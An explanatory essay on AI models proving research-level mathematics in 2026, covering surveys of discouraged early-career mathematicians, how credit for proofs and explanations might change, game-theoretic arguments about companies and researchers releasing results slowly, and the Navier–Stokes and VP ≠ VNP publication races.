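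Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, spent a summer on a question of this sort in a research program for undergraduates. Take three different whole numbers and add them up three at a time, allowing repeats:

0, 1, 2 give 7 different totals

0, 1, 3 give 9

0, 1, 4 give 10

No choice of three numbers gives exactly 8. Anyone can start exploring this with pencil and paper, but Rajagopal's full answer, which describes the possible counts for all sufficiently large sets, is much harder.

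In spring 2026 Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro related questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson, about how large the numbers in such sets have to be. For totals of two numbers, Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers can produce every possible count without using a number above 2ᵏ − 1. The model took 17 minutes to find a construction in which the largest number grows only like k². (For k = 20, 2ᵏ is about a million and k² is 400.) It then made a similar improvement to Rajagopal's work on totals of more than two numbers, in under two hours and with no mathematical help from Gowers. Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis. Rajagopal would have been very proud to find its main idea after a week or two of thought.

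Gowers concluded that supervisors had lost an obvious way to get students started, which was to give them gentle problems, because a model can now solve those. To contribute, a beginner has to prove something models can't. But he noted that students can use models too, so they only need to achieve with a model what it can't do alone. He also noted that combinatorics is unusually focused on problems. In some other fields, people start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads, and he didn't know how well models would do at that.

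The second qualification is weaker than it was in May. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes Gowers as writing, after OpenAI's August results, that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well." The October release then solved problems in many fields. Still, solving problems that people have posed doesn't show that a model can tell which ideas are worth developing.

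ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was a commercial product. In March, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (seewoo5, 2026) had warned that models costing $200 a month could do undergraduate research projects and some of the work of first- and second-year graduate students. The first problems disappeared because of models on sale to the public, so no schedule for releasing a company's internal results would have prevented that.

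### The early-career survey

The best evidence on how young mathematicians have reacted comes from Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. They first surveyed graduate students in their own department at MIT, then opened a longer online form to graduate students and postdocs elsewhere from September 17 to October 8. Colleagues at other universities forwarded the form to departmental email lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and about 85 percent of respondents were graduate students.

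Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9 percent said that their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives figures for several of the questions:

| Question | Unfavorable answer | Favorable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70 percent said lower | 9 percent said higher |
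| Getting a job that leads to a permanent post | 76 percent said harder | 7 percent said easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77 percent said less | 10 percent said more |
| Using AI for research | 55 percent dislike it | 31 percent like it |

Respondents could also choose from a list of worries about the field. Whatever their general opinion of AI, they agreed most about its effects beyond mathematics, the strain on reviewing and unequal access to computing. Unequal access already affects them, since 62 percent of those who said how they paid for an AI subscription used their own money. In the free responses, several people feared that hiring committees would expect dozens of papers, or that universities would have an excuse to hire fewer mathematicians. One asked how a committee would recognize talent if an AI model could replicate the candidate's papers.

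Senior mathematicians don't have that worry, because they established their reputations before the models could do this. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove theorems and to understand ideas better.

Brandenberger and colleagues say that their survey is an informal temperature check, and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and the choice of groups they contacted. People who were upset about AI may also have been more likely to respond. The survey also can't distinguish a small drop in the chance of staying in mathematics from a large one. If the average respondent's chance fell by five percentage points, mathematics would lose few of them, but if it fell by 50, departments would soon notice the loss.

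Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, so the responses may understate how discouraged young mathematicians are now. The timing also means that the mass release didn't cause the discouragement respondents described.

### Applications and places

Figures on what students have done would be better evidence, but the available ones reveal little about AI's effect. In a survey that the Association of American Universities published in July, 55 research universities had admitted 15 percent fewer doctoral students across all subjects for fall 2026 than a year earlier. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) reports that applications from American students rose by 3 percent and those from abroad fell by 21 percent. If AI had scared students away from research, American applications would probably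 have fallen too. Most of these students also applied before the AI results of summer 2026, so the figures can't show how people reacted to those results.

In November, after the survey, Dartmouth College paused admissions to its mathematics doctorate for 2027–28. The program usually admits seven to nine students a year. Dartmouth said it was pausing admissions to review the department, according to a Chinese news report, 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026). An unnamed Dartmouth professor pointed first to weaker federal support for theoretical research and a change in the college's priorities, then added that AI was challenging the traditional way of training mathematicians. D’Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program. Yet There Are Those Who Love It*, notes that the college is trying to cut its spending by $50 million. George Washington University had paused five doctoral programs,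 including mathematics, for 2026–27 because of financial pressure, but plans to offer funded places in mathematics again in the next admissions cycle.

This shows that universities can reduce the number of future readers even if students want to stay in mathematics, and a company can't do much about a college's budget by publishing theorems more slowly. There is no evidence here that students are leaving because of AI.

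### Published results and known capability

AI can discourage a student when a company publishes a proof of the theorem the student was working on, or when the student simply knows that a model could probably prove it. Slow release delays the first but does not affect the second.

In August OpenAI announced a non-sofic group, an infinite group that no finite structures can approximate. Whether such a group exists had long been an open question. One respondent to the survey said the announcement had killed papers that collaborators were writing. If OpenAI had held the result back for 18 months, the collaborators might have finished and published first. They would then have had the experience and the papers, even if OpenAI later revealed that it already had a proof.

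Most of the other complaints would remain under slow release. One research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI and presented it to a visiting graduate student, who then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had decided against at least two projects because a model might solve them at the first attempt after months of human work. A student who avoided AI to learn to think without it had fewer publications than students who used it. One person compared the $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor, and a university weighing those costs would be just as tempted to choose the AI however slowly OpenAI published.

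A small calculation shows when slow release would matter. Suppose a student needs two years to solve a problem. During that time there is a 40 percent chance that a company will publish a solution and, independently, a 10 percent chance that somebody with a public model will. The student's chance of finishing first is

0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent.

If the company delays its results for more than two years, the student's chance rises to 90 percent. If the two risks are swapped, the chance still starts at 54 percent, but the delay raises it only to 60 percent.

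Early in 2026, unreleased models were far ahead of public ones. Scientific American reported that in the first round of First Proof, the best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organizers' tests, and outsiders who made several models work together solved one more. Google and OpenAI solved as many as eight between them. In the second round, a few months later, systems built on public models solved seven of a different set of ten problems.

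This rough comparison suggests that public models catch up in months, while a doctorate takes years. A company that withheld its results but kept selling better models would therefore protect a student's problem for only a small part of the time the student needs to solve it. To protect it for longer, the company would have to delay the models as well.

The survey's timing also gives reason to doubt that slow release would reassure students. For about two of the three weeks the survey was open, OpenAI was saying it had solved more than 100 problems but had not published any of those proofs. Respondents were already becoming discouraged while most of the results were still private. A list of the solved problems would have reassured people working on other problems, but anyone whose problem was listed would still have known that a company had the answer.

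If a company hid what its models can do as well as their results, some students would feel better about their prospects, but they would be choosing a career on false information. Mohammed Abouzaid says a main purpose of First Proof is to be able to tell young people what the field will look like in a few years. Exaggeration can mislead students too. The mathematicians behind First Proof worried about hype scaring them away, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Honest reports of what models can and can't do would help with both problems.

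The better argument for slow release is that it might give departments time to adjust. One respondent wrote that the "breakneck pace of change is exhausting" and was affecting their mental health. Another thought many mathematicians were grieving and would feel more positive with time. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about the survey, reports that more than half of respondents thought their departments weren't doing enough. A year without a sudden mass release could give hiring committees time to decide how to judge papers written with AI. But they could decide that now, and a delay would be wasted if they didn't use it to decide.

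### Training without delay

Students can learn a lot from a problem that a model could solve. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older graduate student needed and that AI could easily do today. The calculation led to a research project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate, so the respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such problems.

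Reserving problems for teaching would work best if supervisors kept them private, as the group with the visitor discovered. Some young mathematicians already avoid describing their current work or listing open problems at the end of their papers, because they fear somebody will run a model on them. But if everyone did the same, students would have fewer published questions to choose from and fewer people to discuss them with.

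Theorems with known proofs are easier to preserve for training, since nobody else can solve them first. Gowers doubts that the pleasure of solving a problem again is enough to justify several years' work. But he thinks working on hard problems gives people an insight into problem-solving that they can't get by reading solutions, and that this also makes them better at working with AI. A supervisor could therefore give a student one of the October theorems without its proof, or ask for a simpler proof than OpenAI's.

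Specialists have already shown that the second kind of project can be real research. OpenAI's non-sofic group bridged a gap between two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a paper that simplified and extended the result. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that Thom said the new concepts came from people's engagement with the proof. A student would need much longer, but a doctorate allows for that.

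The student would also have to resist asking a model for the answer. One respondent, who often has AI explain difficult arguments step by step, finds it harder each time to work through one alone. Another understands papers much faster because the model answers questions they used to save for meetings with their supervisor. Both could accept the advice in Etingof's (2026) student guide, *Use of AI in mathematical research*, to use AI "in order to know more mathematics." A supervisor can test whether this has worked for a student by asking them to explain the proof at a blackboard.

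Students could also write a thesis that explains an important AI-generated proof. Brandenberger and colleagues asked people whether they would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion," roughly what absorption means here, became its main creative task. More than half said no, according to DeepTech. This is a serious problem for slow release, which is meant to keep people in mathematics to do that work.

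Many respondents think that understanding comes from searching for a proof. This helps explain their answer, even though DeepTech also reports that they named understanding a field deeply among their favorite parts of mathematics, ahead of solving problems. One respondent compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountains. You can walk across and see that every plank is solid, but you've never touched the rock in the valley and don't know why the bridge had to be there. Others doubted that anyone would pay for the job, and one suspected that the talk about it came mostly from people who already had permanent posts.

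In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million program for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. The Dartmouth professor estimated that training one doctoral student for five years costs at least $500,000. At that price, the whole fund would train at most 30 students, or about four years of Dartmouth's usual intake. Those students would still need jobs, which depend partly on whether departments reward exposition.

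### Litt's library

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has given the most hopeful answer. His essay "Mathematics in the Library of Babel," inspired by the first round of First Proof, imagines a library where superintelligent AI has written down every possible proof, so mathematicians could read any proof but never add a new one. Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work." He told Scientific American that his own job wouldn't change, because it is already to try to understand things.

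The library is the extreme case of immediate release. If Litt is right that people would be happy to work there, the speed of release matters much less than supporters of slow release fear. The survey is evidence against him, since many young mathematicians don't want to spend their careers on other people's proofs, let alone a machine's. But they answered when jobs still depended on proving new theorems, and some might feel differently if jobs depended on explaining them.

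A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI liked the essay but found it much harder to imagine mathematics in such a world as a profession than as an endeavor. Another replied that mathematicians already teach as well as do research, so the profession could shift towards teaching. That is plausible for a while, because universities need people to teach calculus whatever happens to research. But the shift wouldn't necessarily produce people who can read a 199-page proof about the zeta function, since teaching calculus doesn't require it.

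Litt has also described a much darker outcome. In August he gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at a meeting in OpenAI's offices, and told The Washington Post there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost." He considers this unlikely but thinks mathematicians need to act. This view is compatible with his essay, since people can want to explore a library that nobody will pay them to explore. The essay also starts with mathematicians who are already trained. If Gowers is right that people learn to solve problems mainly by solving them, students who only read in the library would not become the kind of reader Litt has in mind.

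### Chess after the computers won

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Dahlgren expects mathematics to go the same way, with more public interest and people concentrating on the human parts of the subject. Dahlgren also notes that experts find most moves by Stockfish, a leading chess program, standard, and takes this as a sign that people will be able to follow AI-generated proofs too. Given the October manuscripts, that prediction seems optimistic for now.

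The chess comparison is more useful for thinking about training. Beginners at chess play other beginners, then meet stronger opponents as they improve, and a program that could beat them all doesn't spoil their games. Nobody had to release chess programs slowly to preserve this, because tournaments could ban computer help. Young mathematicians had a similar progression from exercises to gentle open problems and then to harder ones, but journals and hiring committees wanted theorems that were new to everybody. By that standard, a beginner's theorem would not count if an AI had already proved it.

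Mathematicians can copy chess only so far. Chess fans pay to watch people play, while universities and governments pay for mathematics partly for the results. The German Mathematical Society also pointed out in November that mathematics, unlike chess, is not a closed system that training can exhaust. Mathematicians can keep asking new questions, so a student's education needn't end with problems that machines have already solved. But departments could borrow the beginners' tournament for the early years, by giving students AI-free projects and judging them against other students. Companies could still publish their proofs as quickly as they like.

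## Who gets credit for understanding a proof that already exists

Anyone who stays in mathematics to explain AI-generated proofs will work in a profession that gives most of its credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Bessis describes unwritten rules under which definitions earn nothing, "expository work counts negative," and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. He quotes Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds." Bessis himself benefited from these rules when he solved a classical problem in his field, which permanently raised his standing, but he thinks his better work was a set of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal.

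These rules are a problem for slow release. A schedule can give specialists time to read a proof, but a young specialist who spends a year on somebody else's theorem may end up with nothing a hiring committee will count. If so, people might ignore ten results a month just as they would ignore 372 at once.

### Claims that stopped other people's work

Jaffe and Quinn raised the same worry in 1993, in *Theoretical mathematics*, about string theorists and other physicists who made striking mathematical claims without proving them. They pointed out that mathematicians traditionally don't give credit twice for the same result. If someone has already claimed a theorem based on a sketch, whoever completes the proof is seen as only filling in the details, even though the same work would count as proving the result if it had been called a conjecture. People therefore avoid the work, and the subject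 becomes what they call a "dead area." Somebody usually fills the gap much later, while working on another topic where credit is still available.

Jaffe and Quinn give as one example the 1895 paper in which Henri Poincaré founded much of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. Serious development of the subject began only 15 or 20 years later. They blame Poincaré, who in their view "claimed too much, proved too little." A new subject might have started slowly anyway, so the example is weaker than they make it sound.

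Jaffe and Quinn proposed that people who speculate should say so, and that mathematicians should reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof. Their rule would not help much with a theorem that Lean has already checked. Poincaré left proofs for other people to find, but once an AI model has produced a formal proof, the only work left is explaining it, which the rule doesn't reward.

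### How Thurston emptied one field and filled another

In the 1970s, Thurston was proving theorems about foliations, which fill a space with layers somewhat like the pages of a closed book. He found proofs faster than he could write papers, and people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

He later gave two reasons why others left. His papers assumed background that few readers had, so newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. Others in the field also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit.

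According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston called for further work in the same 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field, especially work using the geometric methods of earlier researchers, because his own method made the foliations hard to picture. Few people responded, though there was plenty left to discover. Much later, G. Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and showed that many spaces of four or more dimensions have foliations in which every layer passes arbitrarily close to every point. A famous 1965 theorem about three dimensions therefore has no counterpart in higher ones.

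Thurston worked differently on three-manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near each point. He conjectured that they all break into pieces with standard geometries, and proved this for a large class. He explained his way of thinking rather than hurrying to publish every theorem, giving many talks and mailing notes every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts.

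William Thurston was slow to state or publish everything he could prove, and believed that this "left room for many other people to pick up credit." Others published their own proofs of his geometrization theorem for Haken manifolds and developed useful ideas along the way. Grigori Perelman proved the full geometrization conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a different method, much as Thurston had expected.

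Thurston is probably the best precedent for slow release. He held back proofs for years, and the field grew. But he shared explanations in the meantime, while a company with a monthly quota would release a few finished manuscripts and keep the rest. His colleagues also had time to find their own proofs, since nobody could ask an AI model for one.

Jaffe and Quinn had used the same episode as a warning. They wrote that Thurston never fully published his proof, and that for many investigators the claim "became a roadblock rather than an inspiration." Thurston replied that this did not match his experience or that of people in the field he had asked. Neither side counted the mathematicians affected. The alternative proofs support Thurston's account, but they are incomplete evidence because mathematicians who gave up because of his claim would not have published papers on the problem.

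Thurston was glad he had neither kept his discoveries to himself nor presented "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners." A company that withholds a result does the first, and one that publishes 17 million lines of Lean without an explanation comes close to the second.

### Announcing a result without its proof

In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a proof that phase transitions, abrupt changes like freezing, occur in quantum field theory. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and Thomas Spencer had been working on the same problem. When no proof had appeared after two years, they resumed their work and eventually found two proofs of their own. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

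The experience helps explain why Jaffe and Quinn wanted journals to publish announcements only as summaries of papers they had already accepted. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they added that they did not object to people circulating announcements informally.

The theorem on Bessis's last slide was a bare claim too, and nobody wrote it up. His unsubmitted preprint also left out hundreds of pages of routine detail, but other people could use its definitions and supplied much of the missing detail in their 700-page book. Dozens of papers have cited the preprint. Two cases from one career can't settle much, but they fit Thurston's experience with three-manifolds. People will build on ideas they can use even if the proof is incomplete, but from a bare claim they mostly learn that somebody else says they have already proved the result.

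Announcing a result can discourage people from working on that problem while encouraging those who work on neighboring ones. News of the unit-distance result encouraged Bloom and Sawin to try harder, but they were trying to disprove a different conjecture, for which nobody had yet claimed the credit.

The effect on a single researcher depends on how much credit an independent proof earns. Suppose a first proof earns 100 points of career credit, and the researcher has a 30 percent chance of finding one in three years. Knowing the right answer raises the chance to 50 percent. An independent proof of a result that a company already has earns 20 points. A good explanation of a published proof also earns 20 points, and the researcher has a 90 percent chance of producing one. If the company hides its result, assume an even chance that it publishes before the researcher finishes.

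| What the company does | Researcher's expected credit |
|---|---|
| Has no proof | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Publishes the proof | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Announces the result but withholds the proof | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| Hides the result | 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 18 |

With these invented numbers, announcing a result but withholding the proof is worst for the researcher, who can neither explain the proof nor earn many points by finding another. Hiding the result gives the researcher a higher expected score, but only because it misleads them. They expect 30 points and may spend three years on a problem that has already been solved. OpenAI's announcement of September 21 had both disadvantages, because OpenAI told mathematicians that many problems were solved but not which ones.

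The order would change if mathematicians assigned credit differently. Suppose they applied Jaffe and Quinn's rule and treated an announced result as a conjecture until somebody published a proof. If the first published proof earned 80 points, an announced result would be worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 points to the researcher, more than an ordinary open problem. A company that wanted to release results slowly could support this by publishing the statement, the useful definitions and a release date for the full proof. Somebody with another AI model might still prove the result first, in an afternoon, so the rule would work best for problems that only unreleased models can solve.

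### How much a clear explanation would have to earn

The reward for being first also affects people who use AI. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, describes using AI to solve a significant problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Harlev then spent three weeks with an advisor refining the proof until they found what felt like the right idea behind it. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that somebody else would publish first.

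Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off. Suppose two researchers have AI-generated proofs of the same theorem. Being first earns 10 points, and if both take the same time, they are equally likely to be first. A clear paper earns b points, whether or not it comes first.

| | The other researcher polishes | The other researcher rushes |
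|---|---|---|
| You polish | 5 + b | b |
| You rush | 10 | 5 |

If b is 2, you do better by rushing whatever the other person does, so you both rush and expect 5 points each. If you had both polished, you would each have expected 7. Once b is above 5, you do better by polishing, whatever the other person does.

When more people are competing to prove a theorem, clear writing has to earn more credit to make polishing a proof better than rushing it out. If ten people have proofs and the other nine polish theirs, you get 10 by rushing and 1 + b by polishing, where b is the credit for clear writing. Polishing is better only if b is above 9. AI models increase the number of people who can produce a given proof, so explaining a theorem well has to earn nearly as much credit as proving it first.

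Once a company has published a proof, nobody else can get credit for proving the result first, so a reader can only get credit for understanding the proof. Hiring committees, journals and prize committees decide how much credit that earns, and the release schedule doesn't change it.

Harlev therefore asks hiring committees to state in their current job listings which kinds of work they expect to remain valuable, and to give that work real weight. Journals and conferences should do the same in their instructions to reviewers. Harlev wants each organization to choose without waiting for a consensus, partly because the number of new preprints each month has almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. Small journals could probably move first. A single department that did so would take more of a risk, because someone it hired for explaining proofs might later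 need a job at a department that still counted theorems.

### What should count as a contribution

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving authors no credit for anything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. Authors would get credit for what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result. Guo would apply this rule to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect AI use from writing style.

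A student might spend a year with a 100-page AI-generated proof, filling in missing steps, making the notation consistent and discovering that the whole argument rests on one inequality from another field. Guo lists filling in steps and tidying notation among the things AI does well, so only the discovery would count. This makes reading the proof risky, because a student who understood everything but discovered nothing new would get little credit for the year. Even a student who found the inequality would lose credit for it under Guo's scheme if a model released the month before graduation could find it too.

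A committee would also have to decide how much help to give the model when testing what it can reproduce. GPT-6 Astra could prove the bound in the Lipschitz mapping problem but didn't think of it, so Guo's scheme would presumably credit the author with the statement and not the proof.

Etingof and Gerovitch take nearly the opposite view of AI assistance. They want a theorem proved with heavy AI help to count as much as one proved without it, because committees should judge the mathematician rather than where the theorem came from. Committees would rely more on talks, interviews and long conversations. A doctoral thesis wouldn't need to contain the first proof of anything, since its originality could lie in its ideas, questions or connections.

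This is better for readers than Guo's scheme, because a committee can question candidates about a proof they didn't find. But interviewing 300 applicants for an hour each would take one person seven and a half weeks of full-time work. A committee would probably interview only a shortlist, and if it chose the shortlist by counting theorems, many of the best readers would not be interviewed.

The October summit report that Harvard CMSA published suggests that papers using a result should cite whichever reference will help the reader most. This could work even if committees don't change their habits. Suppose a theorem has an unreadable AI-generated proof and one good explanation, and a hundred later papers use the theorem. If they all cite the explanation, its author can show a committee a hundred citations. Under the usual custom, many of those papers would cite only the first proof.

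The summit also advises mathematicians to stop valuing the first proof most, particularly when AI tools can produce it easily. It calls turning a verified AI-generated proof of a significant result into readable mathematics "an important contribution." Departments should also value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI-generated result. This would have helped the collaborators whose papers OpenAI's non-sofic group overtook. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. Departments could also accept research statements that omit future plans, which would presumably reassure applicants who fear that somebody will run a model on their ideas.

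### Braverman on moving the goalposts

All these proposals assume that mathematicians can change what they value. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that doing so is part of their job. For decades they could mostly avoid discussing taste and importance, because solving a notoriously hard problem was reason enough to admire the work. Now that machines can solve such problems, people have to decide openly what counts as good research.

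Braverman expects outsiders to accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, and he thinks they should do it anyway. If someone discovered at noon how to make gold cheaply, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for valuing it much lower by dinner. Mathematicians can likewise value a proof less once proofs become easy to produce.

The comparison explains why credit for proofs should fall, but credit for explanations may not rise. Explanations of AI-generated proofs are scarce in 2026, which should make them valuable, but AI models may soon write good ones. Braverman thinks the value of mathematics lies in people engaging with it, not in the output. On that view, a student deserves credit for understanding a proof even if a machine could have written the same explanation.

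Mathematicians would still have to persuade the people who pay them that this work is worth funding. Braverman thinks outside critics rarely press the complaint about money seriously, and he estimates that only about 8,000 people do academic research in mathematics in the United States. A harder problem is that many young mathematicians in the career survey didn't want to spend their careers digesting proofs. More credit might change some of their minds, but it can't make the work feel like discovery to people who don't enjoy it.

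### Authors and institutions

The dispute over whether an AI model can be an author also affects the credit readers get for understanding a proof. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks mathematicians to refuse authorship to AI systems, according to The Next Web.

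If only people can be authors, someone who masters a machine's proof and takes responsibility for it can write the first paper on the theorem, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did for 3SUM. If a company or a model were the author, that person would be writing a second paper about another author's theorem. The Leiden rule is therefore better for readers, though it could also tempt people to put their names on proofs they only prompted a model to produce.

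A reader who contributes less than an author could still get some credit. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, which allow papers to acknowledge such contributors and describe what each did. The Harvard summit suggests roles such as analysis, validation and writing for large groups. A reader who spent a month checking a proof could then list "validation" on a job application, though the hiring committee would decide how much it counts.

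The institutional changes that Harlev mentions are all in machine learning. The NeurIPS conference has acted against AI-generated writing in its track for position papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* now gives more weight to clear writing and limits how many papers an author can submit each year. The ICLR conference also has a submission quota. These rules encourage authors to write better and submit less, but they don't directly reward anyone for explaining a proof that already exists.

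Baker, who serves on several editorial boards, sees a consensus emerging that mathematics journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it AI produced. Baker agrees, but points out that hiring, tenure and prize committees have long used the prestige of journals to judge people, and will now have to find another way to tell what a person contributed. Some mathematicians would go further. Morris (2026), in *Let’s stop writing papers…*, wants mathematical output to be more varied, and Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, concludes that we don't.

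The discussion has reached FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. On December 4, in his introduction to Braverman's essay, Aaronson asked readers to fill out a survey on how FOCS should change now that AI can prove theorems better than people. If FOCS began to accept papers that explain important AI-generated proofs, a student could list such a paper on a job application next to a new theorem.

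## Whether competing companies could keep to a slow schedule

A company can want people to understand its proofs and still want to publish before its competitors. Proving a famous theorem is good evidence to customers and investors that a company's model is ahead, but much weaker evidence once a competitor has published a proof. Even if every company agreed that slow release was wise, each would have to trust the others to wait.

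### Two companies with the same proof

Suppose two companies have proved the same theorem and agreed to hold it back for a year. If only one publishes now, it gets 10 points and the other gets nothing. If both publish now, they share the credit and get 5 each. If both wait, each gets 7, with 5 for the shared credit and 2 for a better paper and the goodwill of mathematicians.

| | B waits | B publishes now |
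|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A publishes now | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Harlev described for two researchers. Each company does better by publishing now, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 7 they would get if both waited. The numbers are invented, but the outcome is the same whenever a company does better by publishing alone than if both wait, and better if both publish now than by waiting while the other publishes.

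A penalty for publishing early could keep both companies to the agreement. If the penalty were more than 3 points, neither company would break the agreement while the other kept to it. If it were more than 5, a company would wait even if it expected the other to publish early.

Because the companies will face the same choice again, they might also punish each other for cheating. Suppose that once one of them cheats, neither ever waits again. The cheater then gains 3 points today and loses 2 in every later round, so waiting is the better choice if each round has at least a 60 percent chance of being followed by another. For a theorem worth ten times as much, cheating gains 30 points, and the chance would have to be at least about 94 percent. An agreement would probably break first over the most famous problems.

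A company often doesn't know whether anyone else has the proof. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody else will publish it, a company that waits 18 months has about a 40 percent chance (0.95¹⁸) of still being first.

### The race for Navier–Stokes

In August 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic tried a small version of slow release, which lasted little more than two weeks. They had been working on the equations of fluid motion for a year. Buckmaster says that neither employer was involved in the collaboration, and that they used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

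On August 15 they obtained a proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. It showed that the motion can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had checked the proof in Lean by August 22, but Buckmaster found the AI-generated text horrendous, so they held the proof back while they worked to understand and rewrite it.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumor on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and it set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The agents found a proof on September 5, and GPT-6 Astra took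 another 17 hours to formalize and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The rumor was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, not Navier–Stokes itself. It's also unclear how the rumor reached OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, referred to rumors on the internet, but Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, traced the public rumor back only as far as September 4, three days after OpenAI says it began. Woit had heard a rumor that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic about the work and that the news spread from there.

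Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3 to explain that he and Alpöge would soon post a paper and its formal proof together. He spoke with OpenAI twice on September 6, without Alpöge, and says OpenAI told him its proof had needed very little human input. He also says Alpöge had received tips that OpenAI had heard about their progress.

| | OpenAI's account | Buckmaster's account |
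|---|---|---|
| How people guided the model | Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between groups | OpenAI first told him the model had simply received the problem statement, and he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on it |
| Whether the model used the pair's work | Neither staff nor agents saw it before publication, but the company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models | He doesn't know, and he got no answer when he asked about training |
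| What OpenAI offered | A simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognizing the pair's priority | OpenAI would publish a day after the pair, or he would write up OpenAI's result without Alpöge |

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force. He and Alpöge had chosen the same approach, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had introduced, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. OpenAI replies that the official problem allows such a force, it tried every official version of the problem, and the proofs differ significantly. Buckmaster says he isn't accusing anyone, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

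Buckmaster declined both offers. Quanta Magazine reports that he and Alpöge published their results around midnight before September 8, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologized for the writing, called the Euler paper "AI slop" and blamed outside pressure. Gamburd notes that Buckmaster had explained the proof's main ideas to Terence Tao by phone in half an hour, so the pair did understand it. With a few more weeks, they could probably have written a paper that everyone else could read.

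Whoever is right about the data, an inaccurate rumor was enough to end a voluntary delay. That delay involved only two people and a few results, so it was much easier to keep than a company's would be.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on one day

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published the same theorem about four hours apart. It compares two quantities that people calculate from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. If the rows are a, b and c, d, then

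determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

A larger matrix has many more products to combine, and one with 20 rows has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible, so a computer can calculate it for 20 rows in only several thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the conjecture's name. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas for which the number of additions and multiplications needed grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of rows. VNP is a class that contains both VP and the permanent. The conjecture is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

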